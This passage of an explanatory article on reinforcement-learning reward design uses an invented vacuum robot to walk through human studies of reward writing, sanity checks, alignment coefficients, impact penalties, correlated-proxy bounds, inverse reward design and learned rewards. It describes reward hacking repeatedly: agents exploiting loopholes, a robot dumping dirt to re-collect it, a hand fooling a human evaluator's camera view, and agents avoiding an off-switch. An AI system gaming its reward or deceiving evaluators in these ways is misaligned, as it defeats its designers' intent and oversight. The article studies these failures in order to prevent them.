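The participants came from four American research universities. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. They had an hour to train the best agent they could for a task called Hungry Thirsty, which takes place on a grid of 16 squares. The first 12 participants had a grid of 36 squares and struggled with it. Food is in one corner, water in another, and walls block some moves.

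The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have simply given a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from those rewards, but 97% of the participants added extra ones.

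Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward function by computing its best policy and comparing that with the best policy for the real task, so exploration failures like the one in Jueng's grid did not affect the results. Of the reward functions, 83% were valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners.

### Drinking for ever

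Participant 25 submitted these four numbers.

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

The participant gave the best state the highest reward and the worst state the lowest, and judged that being free of thirst matters more than being free of hunger. The best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of individual states is sensible, since a thirsty agent can't eat.

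The arithmetic is clearest when the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the small grid. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.3 per step, or up to 60 points in a run, whereas under the simple answer it would earn nothing. Eating earns 1 per step, which is 0.7 more than drinking. But the agent eventually gets thirsty and has to walk nine steps back at −1 each, which is 1.3 less per step than it would earn by drinking. The agent therefore loses 11.7 points on the walk and needs about 17 meals to recover them. With a 10% chance of thirst at every step, it has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty, and it eats about ten meals on average once it gets there.

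Booth and colleagues analysed transcripts of participants thinking aloud and found that 83% scored how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. They consider this the main cause of the invalid reward functions. A reward of 0.3 is a reasonable score for being hungry but not thirsty, yet the agent can collect it 200 times. The vacuum's designer made the same mistake when she gave +1 for each unit of dirt.

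Going by the percentages, at least nine participants scored states one at a time and still wrote a reward function that was valid in the hardest layout. Knowing about a problem doesn't always prevent it. Participant 23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", because the agent would stay at the water, but then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for exactly that state. It failed in the hardest layout.

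This is one study of one task, so 47% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of good reward functions in the whole field. Most participants were students, including seven undergraduates, and professionals usually have more than an hour. The program also moved the food and water each time a participant trained an agent, so some participants may never have seen the hardest layout. In other ways, the task was easier than writing a reward function for a home robot, because it had only four numbers to set and a known true score.

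### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

Trial and error can also overfit a reward function to the setup used for testing, so that it works badly in others. Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. They trained new agents on every reward function these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had rejected a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. Participant 20 rejected one that kept an agent free of hunger for about 28 steps per run during training, and submitted one that did so for about 0.2 steps with the same algorithm.

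The 68% figure depends on a low threshold. A rejected reward function counted as clearly better if it gained a total of 20,000 steps without hunger across 5,000 training runs, which is only four steps per run. The comparison also ignored the algorithm each participant had chosen.

The computer experiments are stronger evidence that overfitting is possible. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A designer who finds the best reward function for one discount factor has therefore learned very little about which is best for the other.

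Knox and colleagues found the same habit in research on self-driving cars. Eight of the teams whose papers they reviewed described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when a designer is tuning a shaping reward that she keeps separate from the true one, or when she changes the reward function because she has learned something about what she wants from the agent's behaviour. For example, if the vacuum's loud motor frightens the cat out of its corner, she may realise that she cares about noise.

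Trial and error does remove some faults. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers' reward functions, and suggest that designers had noticed any and tuned them away. But tuning can't remove a loophole that no agent has found yet, such as the one involving the rug in the vacuum example.

### Guesses about how to drive

In 13 of the 19 driving papers, the reward functions favoured behaviour that looked sensible, based on guesses about how to drive well. They rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles or steering straight, and one penalised every lane change. These habits are reasonable on most roads, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

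Knox and colleagues studied eight of these 13 papers closely. None of the eight separated the guesses from the true reward, and none discussed whether the guesses might change the best policy, although the theorem on safe shaping was already well known. One team did report this effect in a racing game, where its car failed to take the best line because the reward kept it near the middle of the track.

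### Eight checks for the vacuum

Knox and colleagues turned what they learned into eight sanity checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the last four is a warning. The table shows the results for the vacuum's original rule, which gives +1 per unit collected and no penalty for hitting the cat.

| Check | Applied to the vacuum (all figures invented) | Dumping | The cat |
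|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the reward pay for a method instead of an outcome? | It pays for picking up dirt, and the designer wants a clean floor. | Caught | Missed |
| 2. Does it rank runs as people would? | Dumping all hour returns 55 and cleaning once returns 10. Hitting the cat while cleaning returns 10 and avoiding its corner returns 6. | Caught | Caught |
| 3. Does it accept a sensible amount of risk? | Cleaning beside the cat returns 10 whether or not the robot hits it, so no risk is too high. | Missed | Caught |
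| 4. Does the trained agent use a loophole? | If the robot dumps dirt, the designer compares that run with the same run without the dumping, and gets 55 against 10. | Caught, if training finds it | Depends on the comparison |
| 5. Is anything missing? | The rule has no term for the cat, the rug or the noise, or for the state of the floor. | Perhaps | Caught |
| 6. Does it count anything twice? | It has only one term. Separate penalties for bumps and vet's bills would overlap. | Missed | Missed |
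| 7. Did the designer use trial and error? | If she adds a penalty of 45 because it worked in one room, this check warns her that it may fail in another. | Missed | Missed |
| 8. Is the description of the task complete? | She has to write down that a run lasts 60 minutes, and may wonder what the robot does once the floor is clean. | A hint at most | Missed |

Check 4 can miss the cat because a tie doesn't count as a loophole. If the designer compares the run that hits the cat with one that steers around it and still collects everything, both return 10 and nothing looks wrong. To catch the error, she has to compare the run that hits the cat with one that leaves the corner dirty. Check 5 should in principle catch dumping, since the rule doesn't include a clean floor, but a designer who thinks of collected dirt and a clean floor as the same thing won't notice the omission.

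The second check catches both faults and needs no training. The designer describes two runs, decides which she likes better, and adds up the rewards for each to see whether the one she prefers scores higher. In his lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls this the most powerful method he knows of. The check showed that seven of nine driving reward functions ranked a trip ending in a crash above staying parked.

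Scripting a bad behaviour and checking whether it scores well can find errors even in reward functions written by experts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that simulated humanoid robots scripted to hop while facing backwards or rock in place scored well on a benchmark's walking and crawling tasks. But someone has to think of the bad behaviour before it can be tested, so the vacuum's designer would have to think of the vacuum dumping dirt.

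Knox suggests choosing rewards whose total, the return, has a plain meaning, which may help a designer catch errors. If an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, its return is minus the number of steps it took. If it instead gains 1 point for each step towards the goal, its return is the number of such steps, which it can raise by going back and forth like Klassen's bicycle. Under the vacuum's original rule, the return is the number of times the robot picks up a unit of dirt, including dirt it has picked up before. A designer who writes that description down has nearly found the loophole.

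The last check matters because missing details can change what a reward function means. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely described its task thoroughly. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses nine tenths of its value after 229 steps, which is almost four hours for the invented robot, with its one-minute steps, and 23 seconds for a robot that takes ten steps a second. Some learning programs also clip large rewards before using them, so a penalty of 45 might count for no more than one unit of dirt.

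### Putting a number on agreement

The trajectory alignment coefficient extends the second check to many runs at once. (A trajectory is the record of a run.) Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it as a measure of how well a reward function's ranking of runs agrees with a person's. For each pair of runs the person has compared, a program checks which run has the higher return. The coefficient is

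$$\sigma = \frac{A - B}{\sqrt{(A + B + T_r)(A + B + T_h)}}$$

Here $A$ is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the human agree, and $B$ is the number on which they disagree. $T_r$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $T_h$ is the number that only the human ties. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose the vacuum's designer ranks three runs in which the robot collects 10, 8 and 6 units of dirt once each and leaves the cat alone. The original rule puts all three pairs in the right order, so the coefficient is a perfect 1. She then adds a run in which the robot dumps dirt all hour and leaves 5 units on the floor. She ranks this run last, but the rule ranks it first. The two rankings now agree on three pairs and disagree on three, so the coefficient drops to 0.

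Muslimani and colleagues warn that a set of similar runs can hide this kind of fault. They recommend varied runs, for example from agents partly trained on different reward functions. On the Hungry Thirsty grid, 12 runs gave nearly the same scores as 1,200. A small number of runs may therefore be enough, but a few partly trained vacuums might never empty their bins onto the floor, and the check would then miss that fault.

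A fairly high score can also hide a serious error, because every pair counts equally. In an example from the 2025 paper, a reward function for driving ranks five of six pairs correctly and scores 0.67. The sixth pair compares staying parked with a trip that has a 10% chance of a crash, and the reward function ranks the trip higher.

Two small studies suggest that the coefficient helps people. In the first, from the 2025 paper, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Most of these functions came from participants in the earlier study or were rescaled versions of theirs. When the practitioners saw only the reward functions, they picked the better one 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than guessing. When they also saw the coefficient, they were right 93% of the time. The ranking of runs came from the task's true score, so it contained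 none of the mistakes a person might make.

For the second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 other practitioners the harder task of setting the eight weights in a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. Everyone saw which run an expert preferred in each of 15 pairs, along with the return of both runs. Six people also saw the coefficient each time they changed the weights. Agents trained on the final reward functions from these six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five people. The six also reported about 30% less mental effort.

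With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work also remained slow, as participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The game's own reward function led to a successful landing every time, so even the group with the coefficient fell well short of what was possible. The participants also didn't have to think of what to reward, because Muslimani and colleagues gave them the eight terms and assumed these were enough.

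### From objectives to weights

Designers have the least guidance when choosing a reward function's terms. Knox tells his audience that "There are no best practices!", but adds that this is only true for now. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a three-step procedure.

The designer begins by listing what she wants and asking why she wants each thing, until she reaches objectives that matter for their own sake. A driver, for example, avoids traffic to save time and tolls to save money. The vacuum's designer wants it to collect dirt so that the floor is clean, and to avoid bumping the cat so that the cat stays unhurt and calm. She then finds something measurable to stand for each objective. If the robot could fake one measurement, Shi and Knox advise using several, chosen so that it can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what she wants. Faking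 the readings from both a camera over the floor and a counter in the bin would be harder than faking either one alone.

The second step shortens the list. The designer draws a diagram of which measurements affect which others and assigns each a cost. An algorithm then finds the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything she cares about. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or if everything that affects it is covered.

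This step could bring back the vacuum's original fault. Suppose the designer draws only one arrow into "clean floor", from "dirt collected". The algorithm then treats dirt collected as a sufficient measure of a clean floor, and selects it because weighing a bag is easier than inspecting a room. If she also draws an arrow from "dirt spilled", she has to measure both amounts or inspect the floor itself. The algorithm finds the best answer for the diagram she gives it, so she has to think of spilling when she draws it.

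In the third step she sets the weights by answering questions about invented runs. Suppose the reward has only two terms, the fall in floor dirt and a penalty for each bump, and she has no idea where between 0 and 10,000 the penalty should be. The program asks whether she would rather have one bump or 5,000 units of dirt left on the floor. Her answer rules out half of the range, and ten such questions reduce it to about 10 points. With more terms, each answer works in the same way. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ list the measured totals for two runs and $w$ lists the weights, preferring run A means that

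$$w \cdot (x_A - x_B) \ge 0$$

This inequality rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary. The program picks each question to rule out a large share of the remaining weights. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, so a reward function with ten terms would still need a manageable number.

Shi and Knox present the procedure and its theory but haven't tested it on people or on a trained agent. The designer must be able to list her objectives, find a measurement for each and say what affects what. Her answers must be consistent, and the true reward must be a weighted sum of the chosen measurements. If she forgets the rug in the first step, she has no way to recover it in the other two.

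### Comparing runs that never happened

Asking about invented runs is useful when real ones could harm a cat. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method for producing a reward function without any real or simulated runs. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a short list of features measurable from the agent's observations. They also guess a likely range for each feature's total over a run.

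The program then generates hypothetical runs by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. It selects pairs whose order is still uncertain and that differ in at most two features. A person picks the better run in each pair, and the program fits the weights to those choices. Because the runs are hypothetical, no robot has to hit a cat to produce them. The vacuum's owner might have to choose between a run with 10 units removed and one bump and a run with 6 units removed and no bumps.

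Because the program draws each total separately, it may also produce combinations that the designer would never have considered. If the features include both dirt collected and dirt left on the floor, some of the made-up runs will have a lot of both. An owner who ranks those runs low is telling the program that collecting dirt is worth little by itself, and she can do this without knowing how a robot would produce them. This works only if dirt left on the floor is one of the features.

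Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, using the alignment coefficient to compare the resulting reward functions with known true ones. In one insulin task, a language model answered the method's questions from a realistic written description of the goals, and the coefficient was 0.85. When a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description, the coefficient was 0.27. The method did better in nearly all such comparisons, but worse on a traffic task that required balancing speed against safe distances.

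The answers in these tests came from the true reward function or a language model, not from people. The tests with the true reward function used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, far more than most owners would answer for a vacuum. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also leave open whether people can reason sensibly about runs that may be physically impossible.

Here the language models write the list of features, so the owner doesn't have to think of everything herself. They might well suggest noise or wear on the rug. But every feature has to come from something the robot observes. If its sensors can't tell an open door from a closed one, the reward function will have no term for a cat shut in a bedroom, however many comparisons the owner makes.

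## Can the robot work out what the designer left unsaid?

The methods so far depend on somebody naming a concern before the robot can take it into account. Researchers have looked for ways to make the robot work out the unstated concerns itself. It can avoid changing things it doesn't need to change, treat the written reward as a clue to what the designer meant, or learn the reward from what people do and choose. The figures for the robot are again invented, with $\gamma = 1$.

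### A price on change

Most homes are already arranged roughly as their owners like them, so most ways of changing a home make it worse. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, review methods that turn this idea into a penalty, and write them in a common form:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote, and the baseline $b_t$ is the state the room would be in by default. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state $s_t$ is from the baseline, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for a given amount of change.

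A measure that simply counted changes would treat picking up dirt like tipping over a plant pot. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measure what the agent can no longer bring about:

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \max\big(\rho(b_t, s) - \rho(s_t, s),\; 0\big)$$

The sum runs over all $N$ possible states, and $\rho(x, s)$ measures how easily the agent could get from state $x$ to state $s$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

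Suppose the vacuum's model of the home records only whether the plant pot is standing and whether the bedroom door is open, which makes four possible states. The robot can tip over the pot and push the door shut, but it can't reverse either. At the start it can reach all four states. Once it has tipped over the pot it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. If it then shuts the door as well, the penalty rises to 0.75, even if the designer never thought of the door as a danger to the cat.

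The same measure does not discourage dumping. It doesn't penalize the robot for emptying its bin onto the floor, because the robot can pick the dirt up again, but it does penalize emptying the bin into a sealed bag at the dock, because the robot can never put that dirt back. It also doesn't penalize frightening the cat if the cat calms down by itself.

The measure also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a figure for every pair of states. The crude model of a room with ten patches of floor left out the cat and still had 11,264 states, or about 127 million pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact version is impractical for anything more complex than a small grid.

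*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces the list of states with a set of extra goals, which the agent uses only to calculate a penalty. For each goal, the agent estimates how much reward it could earn after an action and how much after doing nothing, and the penalty is based on the difference. This method, called attainable utility preservation, penalizes gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

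The extra goals can be random. In small grid tests, five random goals were enough to make the agent cautious, although none described the side effect that Turner and colleagues wanted to prevent. This probably works because serious damage interferes with many goals at once. The full method passed all five of their tests, which included leaving an off-switch alone and not wedging a crate in a corner. An agent without a penalty failed three, and an earlier form of relative reachability failed two. Turner and colleagues attribute this last difference to the choice of baseline and to counting gains, and expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices.

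### Compared with what?

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in these methods is often a scenario where the agent does nothing. There are several ways to define it, and Krakovna and colleagues showed with two small tests that a poor choice itself causes bad behaviour.

In the first test, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. If the baseline is the room's starting state, eating the dish counts as irreversible damage, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the person can eat it. Agents with this baseline and a relative reachability penalty scored 0, where 1 is the best possible score, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The vacuum might similarly block the cat's bowl, because it can't refill the bowl once the cat has eaten.

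Using what would have happened if the agent had never acted as the baseline removes this problem, since the person would have eaten the dish anyway, but it causes another. In the second test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. An agent penalized with the version of relative reachability that also counts delays took the vase off, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact counted as a deviation at every step. This agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

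This kind of penalty can bring dumping back even under a rule that doesn't reward collecting dirt. Suppose the designer gives a single bonus of 10 if the floor is clean at any time in the first half-hour. She also subtracts 0.05 per minute for each unit of dirt that is not where it would have been without the robot. A robot that cleans the floor and leaves it clean gets a return of −7.75 at best, and one that stays in its dock gets 0. The best policy is to clean the floor, collect the bonus and immediately empty the bin onto the floor, which gives a return of 7.25.

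Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment only. The agent is then penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents with this baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe. Sometimes, though, people want the agent to undo what it has done. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, which means the wind can blow in and knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it doesn't reduce the penalty.

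Doing nothing is usually safe for a vacuum, though it would be a dangerous baseline for a car on a motorway. The cat is a bigger problem for the vacuum, because almost anything the robot does affects where the cat is a minute later, and a detailed measure of change would count all of that. Lindner and colleagues warn that in such sensitive surroundings an agent may refuse to act unless $\lambda$ is small, but may do real damage when $\lambda$ is small. A designer who lowers $\lambda$ in steps could go straight from a robot that never leaves its dock to one that is not careful enough. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$ for a given level of safety.

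### Staying close to a trusted policy

The designer could also compare the new robot with one she already trusts, such as her previous vacuum. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a trusted policy to define a reasonable proxy as one that tends to rise and fall with the true reward (a correlation $r$ above 0) in the situations that the trusted policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

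The old vacuum never empties its bin onto the floor, so in its runs every unit collected is a unit less on the floor, and $r$ could be close to 1. That says nothing about what happens when a robot starts dumping. The remedy is to charge the new policy for doing what the trusted one rarely did. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the new policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu_0(s,a)$ the same share for the trusted policy. The chi-squared divergence measures how different they are:

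$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \mu_0(s,a) \left(\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right)^2$$

Suppose we record only whether each minute is spent emptying the bin onto the floor. The robot that dumps all hour does this for 5 minutes out of 60. If a fault made the old vacuum do it in one minute out of 1,000, the divergence is about 6.8. At one minute in 10,000 it is about 69, and if the old vacuum never did it, the divergence is infinite. Training subtracts a multiple of the square root of the divergence from the proxy reward, so dumping soon stops being worthwhile.

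Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that still has correlation $r$ with the proxy. They prove that the true reward improves on the trusted policy's by at least

$$r\,m - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the new policy's average proxy reward. Each reward is measured in standard deviations from its mean, with both computed under the trusted policy. For example, suppose $m = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$. If $r = 0.9$, the new policy is guaranteed to improve by at least 0.46. If $r = 0.4$, the bound is −0.52, so the new policy could be worse.

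Liu and colleagues tested their method on five tasks, including traffic control, insulin treatment and the tomato garden with the bucket. Their method did better in the worst case than an earlier one that subtracts a similar penalty but relies on one fixed proxy. Agents trained with the earlier method still did some things that the trusted policy had never done. The separate network that estimates how far an agent's policy differs from the trusted one had received too little training to be accurate, and training it more thoroughly reduced the problem.

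The designer still has to supply $r$, which she can't measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. Their guarantee also covers only policies that do only things the trusted policy sometimes does. That rules out dumping, but also cleaning under the sofa if the old vacuum never went there. If the old vacuum bumped the cat twice a week, staying close to its behaviour does little to protect the cat.

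### The written reward as evidence

When a designer writes a reward function, she has certain situations in mind. What she writes is good evidence of what she wants in those situations and poor evidence of what she wants in others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a method on this observation and called it inverse reward design. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a particular proxy if a robot following it would do well, by her true reward, in the situations she imagined:

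$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\; w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big)$$

The list $\tilde{w}$ holds the weights in the written reward, and $w^*$ holds the weights in the true one. The list $\tilde{\phi}$ holds the average totals, such as units removed and bumps, that a robot following the written reward would produce in the imagined situations. $\beta$ measures the designer's competence. At 0 she writes rewards at random, and at high values she almost never makes a mistake. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the written one.

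Suppose the designer develops the vacuum in a flat without pets and rewards only the reduction in floor dirt. For simplicity, suppose she could have written either +1 or −1 per unit removed. With +1 the robot removes 10 units, and with −1 it would stay in its dock. If $\beta = 0.5$, a designer who wanted a clean floor would have written +1 with probability 0.993, and one who wanted a dirty floor would have written it with probability 0.007. The written reward is therefore strong evidence that she wants the floor clean.

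The robot has no evidence from this flat about how much bumping a cat matters. Its sensors may be able to register contact with an animal, but here the count was always zero. Any true value for a bump would have led to the same behaviour and the same score, so the robot has to treat every value as possible. It then moves to a home where cleaning the 4 units beside the cat carries a 10% chance of a bump.

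| Possible true value of a bump (invented) | Score in the flat without pets | Expected gain from cleaning beside the cat |
|---|---|---|
| −500 | 10 | −46 |
| 0 | 10 | +4 |
| +500 | 10 | +54 |

A robot that averaged over these possibilities would go in, because −500 and +500 cancel and leave a gain of 4. To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case. Staying away from the cat scores 0 under all three rewards, while going in might score −46, so the robot stays away.

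"Inverse Reward Design" tested the idea on a grid where a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps also had 5% lava, which the imaginary designer had forgotten. In the harder versions, the robot had no sensor for lava and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. Robots using inverse reward design still avoided the lava better than robots that took the written reward literally. The inverse reward design robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target.

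Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, found in user studies that treating written rewards as evidence can also make the designer's job easier. People wrote a separate reward function for each environment, and the program looked for a true reward that would explain them all. In the first study, 30 people each worked on five small grids. Averaged over this task and a second one with a robot arm, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing a single reward for all the environments. The gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour in new environments was also 69.8% smaller.

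Participants in the grid study saw the correct path and had to find a reward that produced it, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted. The advantage was also largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and mostly disappeared otherwise. Homes probably differ in this way, since one has a cat and another has a shaggy rug.

This approach removes part of the designer's difficulty with the shedding cat. She wrote a penalty of 45 when there were 4 units of dirt beside the cat, and she would write something like 250 if there were 20 units of fur there. These different penalties are compatible when treated as evidence, because the first implies only that the true penalty is above 40 and the second that it is above 200, so any value above 200 fits both.

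But inverse reward design can't repair the vacuum's original rule. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it assumes the written reward is correct in the environment where the designer developed it. The original rule gives +1 per unit collected, so the highest-scoring policy in the flat without pets is to dump dirt and collect it again all hour. The program would treat 55 units collected and 50 units dumped as an example of what a competent designer wanted, and might infer that she likes dumping.

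The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises along with bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. For the vacuum, a good surprise might be a new kind of carpet that needs cleaning. They suggest that the robot ask the designer about unfamiliar things, which would be more useful than avoiding them forever.

### What an unbroken vase suggests

The robot may be able to learn something from the home before anybody answers a question. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a room with a vase on the shortest path to a door. People have been walking around this room for some time. If they didn't care about the vase, somebody would probably have broken it by now, so an intact vase suggests that they do.

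For each possible reward function, their program simulates what a person with those preferences would have done before the robot arrived, and calculates how likely that behaviour was to leave the room in its present state. It then looks for the reward function that makes the present state most likely.

Suppose a careless owner has a 5% chance of breaking the vase each day, and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. After 60 days, the vase has a 4.6% chance of being intact if the owner is careless and a 94% chance if she is careful. Finding it intact therefore multiplies the odds that the owner is careful rather than careless by about 20. If the vase stands in a corner where even a careless owner would break it only once in 10,000 days, its survival is almost no evidence of how careful she is. Shah and Krasheninnikov found the same limitation in one of their test rooms, where the vase was far from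 the person's usual path.

If a rug still has its pile after five years in a busy hallway, the vacuum has some evidence that people want to keep it that way. An uninjured cat is weaker evidence that people want it unharmed, because cats get out of the way even when people are careless. Dirt on the floor is a bigger problem, because the reasoning used for the vase would lead the robot to infer from a messy room that nobody wants it clean.

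The program deals with this conflict by adding the inferred reward to the written one, with a weight that the designer picks. She has to give the written reward enough weight to make the robot clean, but not so much that it ignores what it inferred from the room about the vase. Shah and Krasheninnikov would prefer the robot to notice such conflicts and ask. Their program also needs a model of how the world works to simulate the past, and they tested it only on small grids.

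### Learning the reward from people

The owner could show the robot what she wants by steering it around the room with a remote control. In an approach called inverse reinforcement learning, a program then searches for a reward function that would make her driving a sensible choice. This approach infers what she wants from her behaviour, whereas inverse reward design infers it from the reward function she wrote. But she has to be able to do the job reasonably well herself. If she hits the table by accident, the program may infer that she meant to.

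*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research plan by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, assumes that judging behaviour is often easier than producing it. A person gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the model's predictions. These steps happen at the same time, so the person can react to new behaviour as it appears. Leike and colleagues hoped that a good enough reward model would solve side effects and other specification problems together, because it could learn vague concepts that nobody knows how to write down.

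The feedback often consists of comparisons. The owner watches two short clips, A and B, and picks the one she likes better. The program adds up the rewards that the current model gives to each clip, $G_A$ and $G_B$, and predicts that she will choose A with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}$$

If the model gives clip A a total of 3 and clip B a total of 1, it predicts an 88% chance that she picks A. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to her choice, which is 0.13 if she picks A and 2.13 if she picks B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all her choices. The same method can fit the weights of a reward whose terms a person has listed, but a neural network can also learn to score camera footage without a list.

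With this approach, the designer only has to see the robot dump its bin in one clip and prefer the other, even if she never foresaw the problem. If she sees the robot tip over the plant pot the next day, she can reject that too, without writing a rule about soil.

### Confusing means with ends

People judge a short clip partly by what they expect to happen next. An owner may prefer a clip of the robot driving towards dirt to one of it sitting still, although neither shows any cleaning. A program that treats her choice as a judgment of only what the clips showed will assign value to driving towards dirt in itself.

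*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Its example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that earns 0 points. From there it can try to reach a stepping stone, which loses it 1 point, and then move on to a goal, which earns it $M$ points and sends it back to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ (epsilon). The agent can also choose to stay on the stepping stone.

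With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always tries to move on earns 0.97 points per step on average, which is the best possible. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone $M/20$, or 5 points, because people like to see the agent there. Under this learned reward, moving on earns an average of 1.03 points per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The trained agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 at every step.

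Marklund and colleagues call a state's expected future reward its value. They prove that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward, however small, produces this result once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. They also show that the mixing can arise when people judge clips by the reward they see plus the value of the final state, but the program treats their judgments as based only on the visible reward. If the clips are single steps from the same starting point, and the program has enough comparisons across all states, the learned reward is just the value plus a constant. In the three-state example, $M$ needs to be only slightly above 1 for the agent to get stuck.

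Potential-based shaping would avoid this mistake, even if it used the same values as potentials, because the agent would get no extra reward for staying on the stepping stone. Under the learned reward, the agent gets more reward for every step it stays there.

An environment is vulnerable when the agent can't return often to states with high reward and can spend a lot of time in states that look promising but earn less than average. The vacuum's home may well meet both conditions. A clean floor takes days to get dirty again, so the robot can't finish cleaning it very often unless it can empty its bin back onto the floor. But it can stay beside the last patch of dirt for as long as its battery lasts. If the owner liked clips that ended with the robot almost finished, a reward model might reward the robot for staying in that state.

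Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. Researchers trained an agent on a learned reward, and it stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect that real learned rewards will rarely mix reward and value in exactly the way their definition requires.

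### Do learned rewards escape reward hacking?

These methods mostly move the problem into the learned model. The agent still trains on a proxy and looks for whatever scores well on it. The simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera was trained on human feedback, and it exploited the limits of what the person could see. Turner and colleagues mention another agent that exploited a learned reward in Pong by keeping the ball in play indefinitely.

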